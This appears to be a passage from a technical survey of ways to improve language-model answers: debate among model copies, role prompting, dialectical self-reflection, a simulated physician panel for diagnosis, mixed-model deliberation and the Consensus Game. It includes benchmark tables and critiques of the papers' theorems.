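The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that a judge's quality score is not a count, so the theorem does not rule out debate improving a story. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model by treating texts with similar meanings as the same answer. When they had copies of Qwen2.5-7B summarise 30 news articles, discussion made little difference. The best single copy scored 27.6 on word overlap with a reference summary, and the debate scored 26.9, 27.7 and 28.3 after one, two and three rounds.

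### Can identical copies tell each other anything new?

There is also an informal argument against debate that does not depend on counting. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same knowledge. They read only the question and one another's text, so no new evidence enters the discussion. Each copy could have written the messages it receives, so according to this argument, discussion cannot add knowledge.

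Both premises are true of a debate without search or other tools. But copies with the same weights can write different things, because each response is sampled separately and uses only part of what the model knows. One copy may recall a theorem that another overlooks. The second copy could have produced the theorem in a different sample, but reading it in this one may change what it writes next.

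A model's weights can imply an answer that the model has not yet worked out. A copy asked for the two prime factors of 8,633 may have to try many divisors. If another copy suggests 89 and 97, the first copy can confirm the answer with a single multiplication. Neither copy has learned anything new about the world, but the first now knows the factors. Many other problems also have solutions that are easier to check than to find.

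The theorem of Zhao and colleagues is compatible with this reply because its limit applies only when the question doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, as when it asks for a stranger's birthday. The number 8,633 determines its own factors, so a model only has to calculate them.

The reply shows only that discussion can help. The copy that checks an answer has the same weights as the copy that proposed it, so if both misread the problem in the same way, the checker will approve the mistake. Independent samples and longer reasoning traces also use extra computation to get more out of the same weights. For discussion to do better than these methods, copies have to recognise right answers that they would have struggled to find, and act on that recognition even when most of the group disagrees.

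### Giving better reasons more weight

The counting model's central assumption is that a right answer with a valid proof and a wrong answer with a faulty proof each add one to the count. This can fail if the copies can partly tell the two apart. If each right answer they read counts double, the expected belief in the worked example rises from 0.6 to 0.68 after one round, and the new vote is right 78.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a vote among ten independent answers. The two votes are equally accurate when right answers have a weight of about one and a half. If wrong answers count double instead because they are more persuasive, the expected belief falls to 0.51.

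Two later papers change the update. Roughly, *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique that training has aligned with the truth, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights each answer by the confidence of the copy that gave it. Either change can make the expected belief drift towards the right answer.

Batra and colleagues found that even untrained copies respond to more than the number of copies that disagree with them. They showed a copy either the final answers of others that disagreed with it or only their reasoning, with the final answers removed. With Qwen, seeing only the answers multiplied the odds of the others' answer over the copy's own by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. On the questions about values for which they report results for all three models, reasoning also influenced the other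 two models more than answers did.

However, the reasoning that changes a copy's answer need not be good. Batra and colleagues also examined cases in which a copy changed its answer during a debate. They made the copy answer immediately after reading the others' responses, before it had written any reasoning of its own. It already gave its new answer in 65% of these cases with Qwen, 52% with Llama and 49% with Gemma, compared with 22%, 35% and 13% for changes during solitary revision. The copies may have done some checking internally while they read, but in about half or more of the debate cases, they did not need to write out their reasoning to reach the new answer.

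Choi and colleagues tried three ways of tilting debate towards the right answer:

- In the oracle version, a copy that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate.
- In the conformist version, a copy keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority.
- In the follower version, a copy adopts the previous majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers afresh.

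These are the results for five copies of Qwen2.5-7B after five rounds, with every copy reading all the others:

| Method | Arithmetic (%) | GSM8K (%) | Formal Logic (%) | Average of seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 67.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| Conformist | 89.0 | 91.3 | 50.8 | 75.2 |
| Follower | 90.0 | 91.3 | 54.0 | 75.8 |
| Oracle | 94.0 | 96.7 | 68.3 | 82.9 |
| Vote without debate | 99.0 | 94.0 | 54.0 | 76.9 |

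(Choi and colleagues give a slightly higher Formal Logic score for ordinary debate here than in their main comparison, which also raises the average.)

The oracle version needs an answer key, so it can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown. It shows how much debate could gain if copies never abandoned a right answer, and how rarely some copies switched from a wrong one. It scored only 59.7% on HH-RLHF, which has just two options. A copy that guessed at random in every round would almost certainly choose the right option at some point and keep it.

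The conformist and follower versions need no answer key, and both were clearly better than ordinary debate. But they treat the majority answer as the correct one, so the debate tends towards the result of a vote. Neither beat the plain vote's average of 76.9% at any of the three debate lengths, whether each copy read all the other copies' responses or only some.

### When debate is supposed to beat a vote

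Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from different assumptions and conclude that debate does beat a vote. In their model, a copy first settles on a concept, meaning an interpretation of the task, and then answers according to it. Reading the other responses changes how likely each concept seems. Writing θ for a concept, x for the task and z₁ to zₙ for the responses, the copy's updated belief is

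P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

A response can therefore count for more than one vote if it would be much more likely under one concept than under the others. Hu and colleagues assume the following:

- The true concept leads to the right answer more often than any other concept does.
- The task itself is more likely under the true concept than under any other.
- No copy rules out any concept in advance.
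- Given the concept, a copy's response doesn't depend on the task or on earlier responses, and the copies' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one of the first responses fits the true concept better than any other concept.

Two theorems follow from these. The first is that expected accuracy in the next round is higher when at least one response fits the true concept best than when none does. The second is that the final result of the debate is more accurate than a majority vote on the initial responses.

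The assumptions do not quite support either theorem. Suppose there are two concepts. If one response favours the true concept by two to one and two others each favour the false one by the same margin, together they favour the false concept by two to one. The copy would do better with three responses that fit both concepts equally well, even though none of them fits the true concept best. The first theorem therefore also needs to assume that the misleading responses do not outweigh the good one.

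The proof of the second theorem compares the accuracy of individual copies before and after debate. It treats the gap between the accuracy of one copy and that of a vote as a small error that disappears in large groups, but this gap grows with group size when copies are right more often than not. If each copy is right 60% of the time, a vote among five independent copies is 8.3 points more accurate than a single copy, and the gap approaches 40 points as more copies vote. The proof would therefore show at most that debate makes each copy more accurate, which is not enough to show that debate beats a vote.

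The assumption that copies respond independently is also doubtful, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because copies may imitate one another or share strong biases. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model and notes that debate can reinforce a shared misconception when responses are correlated. If a copy counts five versions of one mistake as five separate pieces of evidence, it will become far too confident in that mistake.

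Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) consider the two theories compatible in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. They say debate is neutral when the copies are symmetric, as Choi and colleagues assume, and corrective when at least one response is right or highly informative. But the presence of a right answer cannot distinguish the two cases, because in the worked example at least one of the five first answers is right 99% of the time and the expected belief still does not change. The difference depends on whether right answers are more convincing than wrong ones.

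Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect of debate on accuracy varies from model to model. They had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds and compared the results with a vote on the copies' first answers. Most of the tasks involved judging other answers, such as choosing the better of two responses. Across 22 pairs of model and benchmark, debate scored higher than voting in 15, lower in six and the same in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only proprietary model, did better with debate on all six benchmarks. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction, it scored 81.8% with debate and 77.8% with voting. Llama 3.1-8B did worse with debate on questions about whether statements about sport were plausible, scoring 74.0% compared with 81.8% for voting. Many of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the debates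 could generate up to eleven times as many answers as the vote counted.

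## One model playing several roles

Copies of one model soon agree because they have the same weights and receive the same text. Role prompting is meant to vary that text by having the model write in different roles, often in a single response. The designs differ mainly in who picks the roles and whether any role has to disagree.

### A panel that the model picks itself

*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduces Solo Performance Prompting, in which the model chooses which roles to play. The prompt contains a general instruction and two worked examples: a number puzzle solved with a maths expert, and a poem written with participants who include a ten-year-old reader. Given a new task, the model first lists the participants it needs, always including a leader called AI Assistant. The participants share what they know, and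 the leader writes a solution. The others then criticise it, and the leader revises it until everyone is satisfied.

In this invented example, a model works out how many posts a straight 100-metre fence needs if the posts stand ten metres apart. The model lists a fence builder and a maths teacher as participants. Writing as the assistant, it proposes: "100 divided by 10 is 10, so the fence needs 10 posts." As the fence builder, it objects: "That counts the gaps. You need a post at both ends." As the maths teacher, it adds: "Try a 20-metre fence. The posts stand at 0, 10 and 20 metres, so two gaps need three posts." As the assistant again, it concludes: "Then ten gaps need 11 posts."

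Because one model wrote both parts, the fence builder's role can help only by making the objection more likely to appear.

Wang, Mao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on three kinds of task. In the first, the model had to write a story that included the answers to five or ten trivia questions. In the second, based on the game Codenames, it gave a one-word hint for a set of target words and then tried to pick out those words from the hint. The third was a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house. These are the scores:

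| Method | Story, 5 questions (%) | Story, 10 questions (%) | Codenames (%) | Logic puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Step-by-step working | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| One round of self-review | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Self-chosen panel | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

The panel scored highest on every task, although it led step-by-step working by only 2.5 points on the logic puzzles. The comparison did not include a vote among several samples.

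It is less clear that the roles themselves produced the gain. On stories with a single trivia question, all the methods scored about the same. If writing as a fan of the singer Jay Chou helped the model remember his albums, it should help whether the story has one question or ten. Stories with one question may have left less room for improvement, but the panel may also help simply because it makes the model work out each answer before it starts writing the story.

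Replacing the chosen participants with a fixed "Expert" lowered the score on every task. But the model sometimes stopped before reaching an answer, as if someone else were meant to reply, so unfinished responses may account for some of the drop. Giving each participant a written profile did not help. Wang, Mao and colleagues say they don't know how much a persona improves a model's knowledge of a subject.

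The method did not help GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 13B, and Llama often stopped after listing the participants. Wang, Mao and colleagues compare this with children, who start to play pretend roles at two or three. The weaker models may simply have had trouble following a long and unusual format.

### An argument for every answer

A panel may never consider the right answer if no participant suggests it. In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) therefore have the model write one argument for and one against each candidate answer. The model then ranks the arguments and returns the answer with the strongest case. If the question doesn't list options, the model first proposes some.

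For the fence, the candidates might be 9, 10 and 11. A model that answers 10 immediately may never write down the case against it, which is that the last gap needs a post at its far end. This method makes the model try to write that case. In another version, the model writes down what would have to be true for each answer to be correct, then ranks these assumptions by plausibility.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy tested nine models on nine tasks, for 81 model-task pairs. At least one of the two versions of their method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 47 pairs, and both did in 35. The size and direction of the effect varied between tasks. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 64.7% to 78.9% on the written-answer version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but fell from 71.4% to 64.1% on CommonsenseQA. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 82.3% to 91.9% on the written-answer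 version of TruthfulQA, where it also graded the answers, but fell from 65.5% to 56.4% on the multiple-choice version, which has a known correct option.

Smaller models benefited more. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters gained an average of about three points over step-by-step working, while the two largest gained about one. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that larger models already reason well enough without the method and can also argue convincingly for wrong options. The second explanation would be a problem for any form of internal debate, because models that argue better can also defend their mistakes better.

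The method also takes more computation than the single line of reasoning Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy compared it with, because a question with four options requires eight arguments and a ranking. It isn't known whether a vote among eight or nine sampled answers would have done as well.

### Thesis, antithesis and synthesis

Dialectical prompting starts from one answer and builds an objection to it. The idea comes loosely from the philosopher Hegel, who described how a view can produce its own opposition and how a third view can then combine what is right in both. Abdali, Solodko and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*, turned this into a loop. The model imagines someone who has noticed a defect in the current answer and writes an opposing view that corrects it. It then writes a third view that unifies the two, and this becomes the starting point for the next round.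 If T is the current answer, A the step that writes the opposition and S the step that unifies them, then

Tᵢ₊₁ = S(Tᵢ, A(Tᵢ))

They ran three rounds with five models on four benchmarks and compared the results with ordinary self-review. The dialectic scored higher in 15 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the same in three and lower in two. Its average lead was 1.8 points. Its largest lead was with Qwen3-8B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, where accuracy was 65.8% compared with 58.5% for self-review. GPT-4o scored the same with both methods on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and slightly worse with the dialectic on GSM-Hard.

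These figures somewhat favor the dialectic. Abdali and colleagues tried two ways of setting the temperature and reported the better result for each benchmark, which raised some scores by up to 1.3 points. They also did not test a vote among seven samples, which would have matched the seven texts that the dialectic produces over a first answer and three rounds.

The loop can also generate ideas in subjects such as physics and philosophy. In these runs, GPT-4o had more difficulty producing meaningful opposition in later rounds and sometimes repeated an earlier objection. Abdali and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the idea has become comprehensive and stable. It could equally mean that the model can't generate any more objections, though others may exist.

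In other versions, the second voice can agree with the first. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) has the model give an answer (the thesis), comment on whether it is correct and why (the antithesis), and then make a final decision (the synthesis), which doesn't have to be a compromise.

Candussio tested this on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and gave the model the relevant passages at every stage. In one question, the model must find the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife. One passage gives Miller's stage name, Ewan MacColl, and another describes the American singer Peggy Seeger, who married Ewan MacColl. A model that misses the connection might answer "English", which is Miller's nationality. The pipeline outperformed direct answers by significant margins and consistently beat step-by-step working alone. However, the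 checker could compare answers with the passages, while a model answering from memory has only its own recollection to check against.

Requiring a checker to disagree prevents it from approving a mistake, but also makes it attack correct answers.

### Degeneration of thought and the forced opponent

The main argument for forcing disagreement comes from Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They describe a problem they call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in an answer no longer produces new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong. They suggest this happens because the model has learned biases from its training data, tends to stick to its earlier position, and receives no outside feedback.

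In one experiment, researchers had models either reflect on an answer or debate it for five rounds, then checked by hand whether each round disagreed with the one before. Models that reflected alone rarely disagreed with themselves.

Their remedy gives the same model three roles. An affirmative side answers the question, and the prompt tells a negative side that it disagrees and must give its own reasons and answer. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution and ends the debate if it has. Otherwise the debate continues for up to three rounds, after which the judge picks an answer from the whole transcript.

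One of their examples is a puzzle about two circles. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of it without slipping. How many times does A turn? The answer is four. If A has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4r, a distance of 8πr, and 8πr / 2πr = 4. Dividing the distance around B by the distance around A instead gives 6πr / 2πr = 3. When the model reviewed this second answer alone, it concluded that it had used the right formula and calculated correctly. In the debate, the negative side objected that A also turns once by travelling around B, which makes four.

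On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a direct answer, 27.5% after reviewing its own work, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with the debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% with a direct answer. The debate got 15 more questions right than the vote. Liang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their experiments. If this applied to the vote too, its samples would have been nearly identical, so voting would have made little difference.

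The debate also helped GPT-3.5 translate ambiguous Chinese sentences. In one case, the literal translation was "Eat up an enemy division", and the model kept it after reviewing its own work, but the debate produced "Eliminate an enemy division". For sentences with an ambiguous word, professional translators rated the direct translations 3.14 out of 5 on average, the self-reviewed ones 3.43 and the debated ones 3.78.

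Liang and colleagues also found that the two sides' translations differed much more than a model's translations before and after self-review (49.7 versus 19.3 on a scale from 0 to 100). This is partly because the prompt tells one side to disagree. The share of translations that misread the ambiguity fell from 29.0% to 24.8%, which is better evidence that the disagreement was useful.

Trick questions are a favourable test for a forced opponent, because the first answer is usually wrong. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p. When it is wrong, the opponent finds the right answer with probability q. When one side is right, the judge picks it with probability j. The debate's accuracy is then

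accuracy = j × (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose that when the first answer is wrong, the opponent's answer is right 30% of the time. If the first answer is right 26% of the time, debate improves accuracy as long as the judge picks the right answer in more than 54% of the debates where one side has it. If the first answer is right 90% of the time, the judge has to do so in about 97% of those debates to avoid lowering accuracy. An opponent that must always object is therefore most useful when there is already reason to doubt the first answer.

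When GPT-3.5 played every part in the translation debates, the judge chose the negative side 104 times and the affirmative side 87 times, with nine ties. When GPT-4 played every part, the judge chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times. Liang and colleagues believe this preference for the negative side contributed to the improvement, because the affirmative side tends to make the obvious mistake on difficult tasks. On easier tasks, the same preference would lead the judge to reject many correct answers.

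Some encouragement to disagree improved the translations, but telling the two sides to disagree on every point did not give the best results. Liang and colleagues speculate that the debate then becomes more about winning than about finding the truth. Forcing the debate to continue after the judge would have stopped it made the translations worse. Adding a third and fourth debater lowered the translators' rating from 3.69 to 3.58 and then 3.49, apparently because the models lost track of the longer discussion.

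Degeneration of thought may also be less severe in newer models. The recent models that Stav and colleagues tested improved their average scores by reviewing their own answers, without an opponent.

### A panel of physicians

Microsoft has applied role prompting to medical diagnosis, where a model can also use the discussion to choose what evidence to collect. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The model starts with a few sentences summarizing the patient's case. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model holds the case file and reveals only what the first one asks for. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the second model makes up one consistent with the rest of the case. A third model compares the final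 diagnosis with the published one. Each visit costs $300, and tests are charged at a US health system's prices.

In Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a single model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
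- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a discussion, the panel agrees on what to ask or order next, or gives a diagnosis if it is confident enough. These are the results with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025:

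| Set-up | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel cut costs by 40% and correctly diagnosed about ten more of the 304 cases. The cost reduction was statistically significant, but accuracy rose significantly only when several panels worked on each case independently and a further panel chose between their diagnoses. The panel helped most other models more than it helped o3, and it raised accuracy across models by an average of 11 percentage points.

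In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 treated antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. On the panel, the decisive idea came from Dr. Hypothesis, the role that lists possible causes, rather than from the role assigned to object. In the first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin from inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

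However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the discussion. The prompt for o3 alone asked for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis but did not mention cost, while the panel had a member devoted to saving money. A single model instructed to avoid unnecessary tests might have achieved some of the same savings. The most accurate set-up also combined several independent attempts, so it should be compared with the same number of combined attempts by o3 alone.

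The panel can obtain new information, unlike a debate over a fixed question. Each question or test brings in facts the model did not have, so the limit proved by Zhao and colleagues does not apply. A role that prompts one good question can be valuable even if all five doctors have the same medical knowledge and misconceptions.

Nori and colleagues also tested 21 practising physicians, who diagnosed 19.9% of a subset of 56 cases correctly at an average cost of $2,963. The physicians were generalists and could not search online or consult colleagues. The cases were selected for difficulty, and none of the patients was healthy. The results therefore don't show how the system would perform in an ordinary clinic, or how often it would diagnose disease in healthy people.

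### Whether roles supply real diversity

A role changes what a model pays attention to, but not what it knows. An optimist and a pessimist played by the same model may disagree about whether a plan will work and still both get the same date wrong. Assigning roles makes a vote more useful only if it makes the voters' mistakes less correlated. Different tones of voice aren't enough to do this, and the eccentric personas in the study by Ferreira and colleagues lowered the average score.

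Roles such as Dr. Challenger and Dr. Stewardship are more likely to help because they give the model different tasks. Dr. Challenger searches for contrary evidence and Dr. Stewardship compares prices, which can reveal information that a single line of reasoning would miss.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) compares copies of one model with a group of different models. It uses three small models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The study adapts an experiment in which small groups of people discuss a question and researchers average the groups' answers. With people, this average can be more accurate than the average of a larger number of independent answers.

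Their procedure had up to three stages. First, each model answered the question alone and wrote a short justification. Groups of three models, one from each company, then discussed the question in a simulated chat room for up to ten rounds and tried to reach a consensus. The models could not see one another's first answers unless a model mentioned them in the discussion. In most of the studies, each model then gave a second private answer, which could differ from the consensus. No model was assigned to play an opponent, and there was no judge.

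In the estimation study, the models looked at 14 photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks were inside. The true counts ranged from 38 to 589. Each model made 12 independent estimates per photograph, which gave 36 estimates and 12 groups. The researchers measured the error as

error = (log₁₀ estimate − log₁₀ true count)²

so that doubling the true count and halving it are equally bad. The average of a group's three starting estimates had a mean error of 0.195, and its consensus had a mean error of 0.164. In more familiar terms, a typical estimate went from being wrong by a factor of about 2.8 to a factor of about 2.5. The models' private answers improved too, from a mean error of 0.230 before the discussion to 0.159 after it. Models that saw the others' numbers without discussing them also improved, but by less.

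For each of the three models, the researchers ran 56 groups made up of three copies of that model. They found no reliable difference between the consensus and the average of the copies' starting estimates. The results were about four to six times more likely if discussion had no effect than under the range of possible effects they considered. Mixed groups did improve, even when the researchers used a random sample of only 56 of them. The copies had just as many rounds to think and talk, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The result was similar when the models rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

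This fits the counting model of debate, in which debate between identical copies does not tend to move their average belief towards the truth. Different models start with different beliefs, so a discussion can improve on their average if the more accurate models are also more persuasive. That may be what happened with the jars, where Gemini was by far the best at estimating. A discussion can move the other two models towards Gemini's estimate, while averaging gives all three equal weight. Three copies of Gemini were more accurate than the mixed groups.

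The copies had no assigned roles, so the experiment doesn't rule out that well-chosen roles could help. Those roles would have to make the copies differ in ways that improve the group's answer. Mixing models doesn't guarantee useful differences either. On the exam-style questions used by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams did slightly worse with debate than with a vote.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also had the models forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup, 44 events in all. The models had no search tools, and their training data ended before the draw. Each event received 12 independent forecasts and four group forecasts, all made before its round began. The researchers scored the probability given to the betting market's favourite using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for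 a win, 0 otherwise), so lower scores are better.

The average of the group forecasts was more accurate than the average of the independent ones for 31 of the 44 events. The groups' accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from that of Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, even though the market prices reflected information about recent results and injuries that the models did not have. The independent forecasts were only slightly less accurate than the market, so the discussion improved forecasts that were already good.

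The improvement might also have come from discussion making the models more confident in the favourites. Averages of separate forecasts are often too cautious, and the favourites won 35 of the 44 events. A forecaster who gave every favourite a 60% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.201, while one who gave them 75% would have had a better score, 0.165, without knowing more about any particular match. The football study did not include groups of identical copies, which would have helped to show whether differences between the models mattered.

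Gemini alone was more accurate than the mixed groups at forecasting, as it had been with the jars. But it was the least accurate of the three models at rating conference papers, where Claude did best. In the remaining study, it was also the least accurate at spotting sabotage by another AI system. A mixed group is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best for the task.

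## Reconciling the answers a model writes with the answers it rates as correct

A model can disagree with itself without playing any roles, because there are two ways to get it to choose an answer. It can write one, or it can rate each proposed answer as correct or incorrect, and the two methods often favour different options. Suppose a small model has to choose between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia, with these invented probabilities:

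| Request | Sydney (%) | Canberra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the correct answer | 60 | 40 |
| Write an incorrect answer | 40 | 60 |
| Rate this answer (chance of "correct") | 30 | 70 |

The model is more likely to write Sydney but also more likely to rate Canberra, the right answer, as correct.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) measures this mismatch by having a model answer a question and then asking it whether that answer is correct. *RankAlign* (2025) uses a stricter test that compares the model's writing and grading scores across all the candidate answers. The mismatch was very common in early open models. *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) tested LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on four multiple-choice benchmarks and found that writing and grading conflicted on 46% to 69% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

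### The Consensus Game

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reconciles the two methods by treating them as players in a cooperative game, a generator and a discriminator. A coin toss decides whether the generator is told to give a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator then picks an answer from a fixed list of candidates. The discriminator sees the answer but not the coin toss, and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

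Write v for the instruction (correct or incorrect) and y for the answer. If π_G(y | v) is the generator's probability of picking y under instruction v, and π_D(v | y) is the discriminator's probability of guessing v after seeing y, then

expected payoff = ½ Σ π_G(y | v) × π_D(v | y)

where the sum runs over both instructions and all the candidate answers. In the example the expected payoff is 0.46. The players would do better by guessing at random, which pays 0.5.

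The natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. However, some of this game's equilibria are unrelated to the truth, because the players can coordinate on any meaning for the words. Jacob and colleagues use the example of a question about Barack Obama's birthplace. If the generator answers "Nairobi" when asked for a correct answer and "Honolulu" when asked for an incorrect one, and the discriminator labels "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect, both players always score 1.

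Regularisation is meant to prevent this by penalising each player for moving away from its starting beliefs, which come from the language model. The generator maximises

expected payoff − λ × KL(π_G, starting π_G)

and the discriminator maximises the same expression with its own probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × log(p / q), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as p moves away from q. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

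The starting beliefs are rescaled versions of the model's probabilities. For the generator, the procedure divides the chance of writing an answer when asked for a correct one by its total chance under both instructions, so that an answer gains nothing from being a common phrase. For the discriminator, it divides each answer's rating by the total across all answers, which corrects for a model that approves of nearly everything. It then makes each player's probabilities add up to one again. (The numbers in the example are ones that rescaling leaves unchanged.)

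### Two rounds of play

The players improve their strategies over many rounds. After round t, the generator calculates how well each answer has been paying off:

Q_G(y | v) = ½ × the average of π_D(v | y) over the rounds so far

It then updates its probabilities to

new π_G(y | v) ∝ exp{ [Q_G(y | v) + λ × log(starting π_G(y | v))] / [1/(ηt) + λ] }

where η is a learning rate. The discriminator does the same with the roles exchanged.

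Take λ = 0.1 and η = 10, so that the divisor is 0.2 in the first round and 0.15 in the second. When the generator has to be correct, Q is 0.15 for Sydney (half of 0.3) and 0.35 for Canberra (half of 0.7). Adding 0.1 × log 0.6 and 0.1 × log 0.4 gives 0.099 and 0.258. Dividing by 0.2 and taking exponentials gives 1.64 and 3.64, so the generator's new probability for Sydney is 1.64 / 5.28, or 31%. The same calculation for the discriminator, and for the next round, gives these results:

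| Stage | Generator picks Sydney as correct (%) | Discriminator rates Sydney correct (%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 0.46 |
| After round 1 | 31 | 52 | 0.49 |
| After round 2 | 42 | 30 | 0.53 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.99 |

In the first round, each player responds to the other's starting position, and they nearly swap preferences. In the second, each responds to the other's average over both rounds, and both favour Canberra. Canberra wins because the discriminator's preference for it (70 to 30) is stronger than the generator's preference for Sydney (60 to 40).

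Jacob and colleagues set both constants to 0.1. With that learning rate, both players would be within half a percentage point of 50% after the first round, and they would take far longer to agree. They ran 5,000 rounds, which took about a fifth of a second because the language model only supplies the starting probabilities. Their method, equilibrium ranking, then picks the answer that one of the players ends up rating highest.

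### How much the starting beliefs restrain the players

In the long run, a player's probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(Q / λ). Since Q can't exceed 0.5, when λ is 0.1 agreement can multiply the odds of one answer over another by up to e⁵, or about 148, which is more than enough to override a starting preference of 70 to 30.

The penalty doesn't eliminate the wrong code in the example. If both players were already almost certain of Sydney, neither would gain by changing, which makes their agreement an equilibrium too. The starting beliefs mainly determine which of the two equilibria the players reach. If the generator had started at 70% for Sydney and the discriminator at 40%, the same procedure would have ended with both almost certain of Sydney. A stronger penalty removes the second equilibrium but can leave the players in disagreement. With λ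 at 1, the generator would end at 55% for Sydney and the discriminator at 31%.

The final probabilities are also poor measures of confidence. Both players end up giving Canberra a probability of at least 99%, although the model never gave it more than 70%. If the starting probabilities of the two cities were swapped, the players would end up giving Sydney about the same high probability.

### Results on the first LLaMA models

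Jacob and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, open models from 2023. ARC is a set of school science questions, RACE tests reading comprehension, and HHH asks which response is more helpful, honest and harmless. These are the results for LLaMA-7B:

| Benchmark | Plain writing (%) | Starting generator (%) | Starting discriminator (%) | Equilibrium ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
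| MMLU | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| ARC Easy | 68.2 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE Middle | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| RACE High | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| HHH | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

(The last column uses the final discriminator. The final generator scored about the same.)

Equilibrium ranking beat plain writing on every benchmark, but much of the gain came from rescaling the probabilities before the game. On ARC Challenge, rescaling the generator's probabilities accounted for 9.2 of the 11 points. In ten of twelve comparisons across both models, the game scored 1.4 to 3.9 points higher than the better of its two starting players. The better player varied between benchmarks, and the game removes the need to know in advance which one it is. The worst result was on HHH with LLaMA-13B, where the discriminator scored 69.2% before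 the game and 61.1% after it. Using different penalties for the two players raised the score to 70.6%.

The best-known result was that a small model could beat much larger ones. With equilibrium ranking, LLaMA-7B scored 58.3% on ARC Challenge, compared with 56.0% for LLaMA-65B and 53.0% for Google's PaLM-540B. On RACE High it scored 56.4%, compared with 51.6% and 49.1%. But LLaMA-7B's starting generator already beat both larger models on both benchmarks before the game. The larger models' scores came from earlier papers and did not include the rescaling, which might have helped them too.

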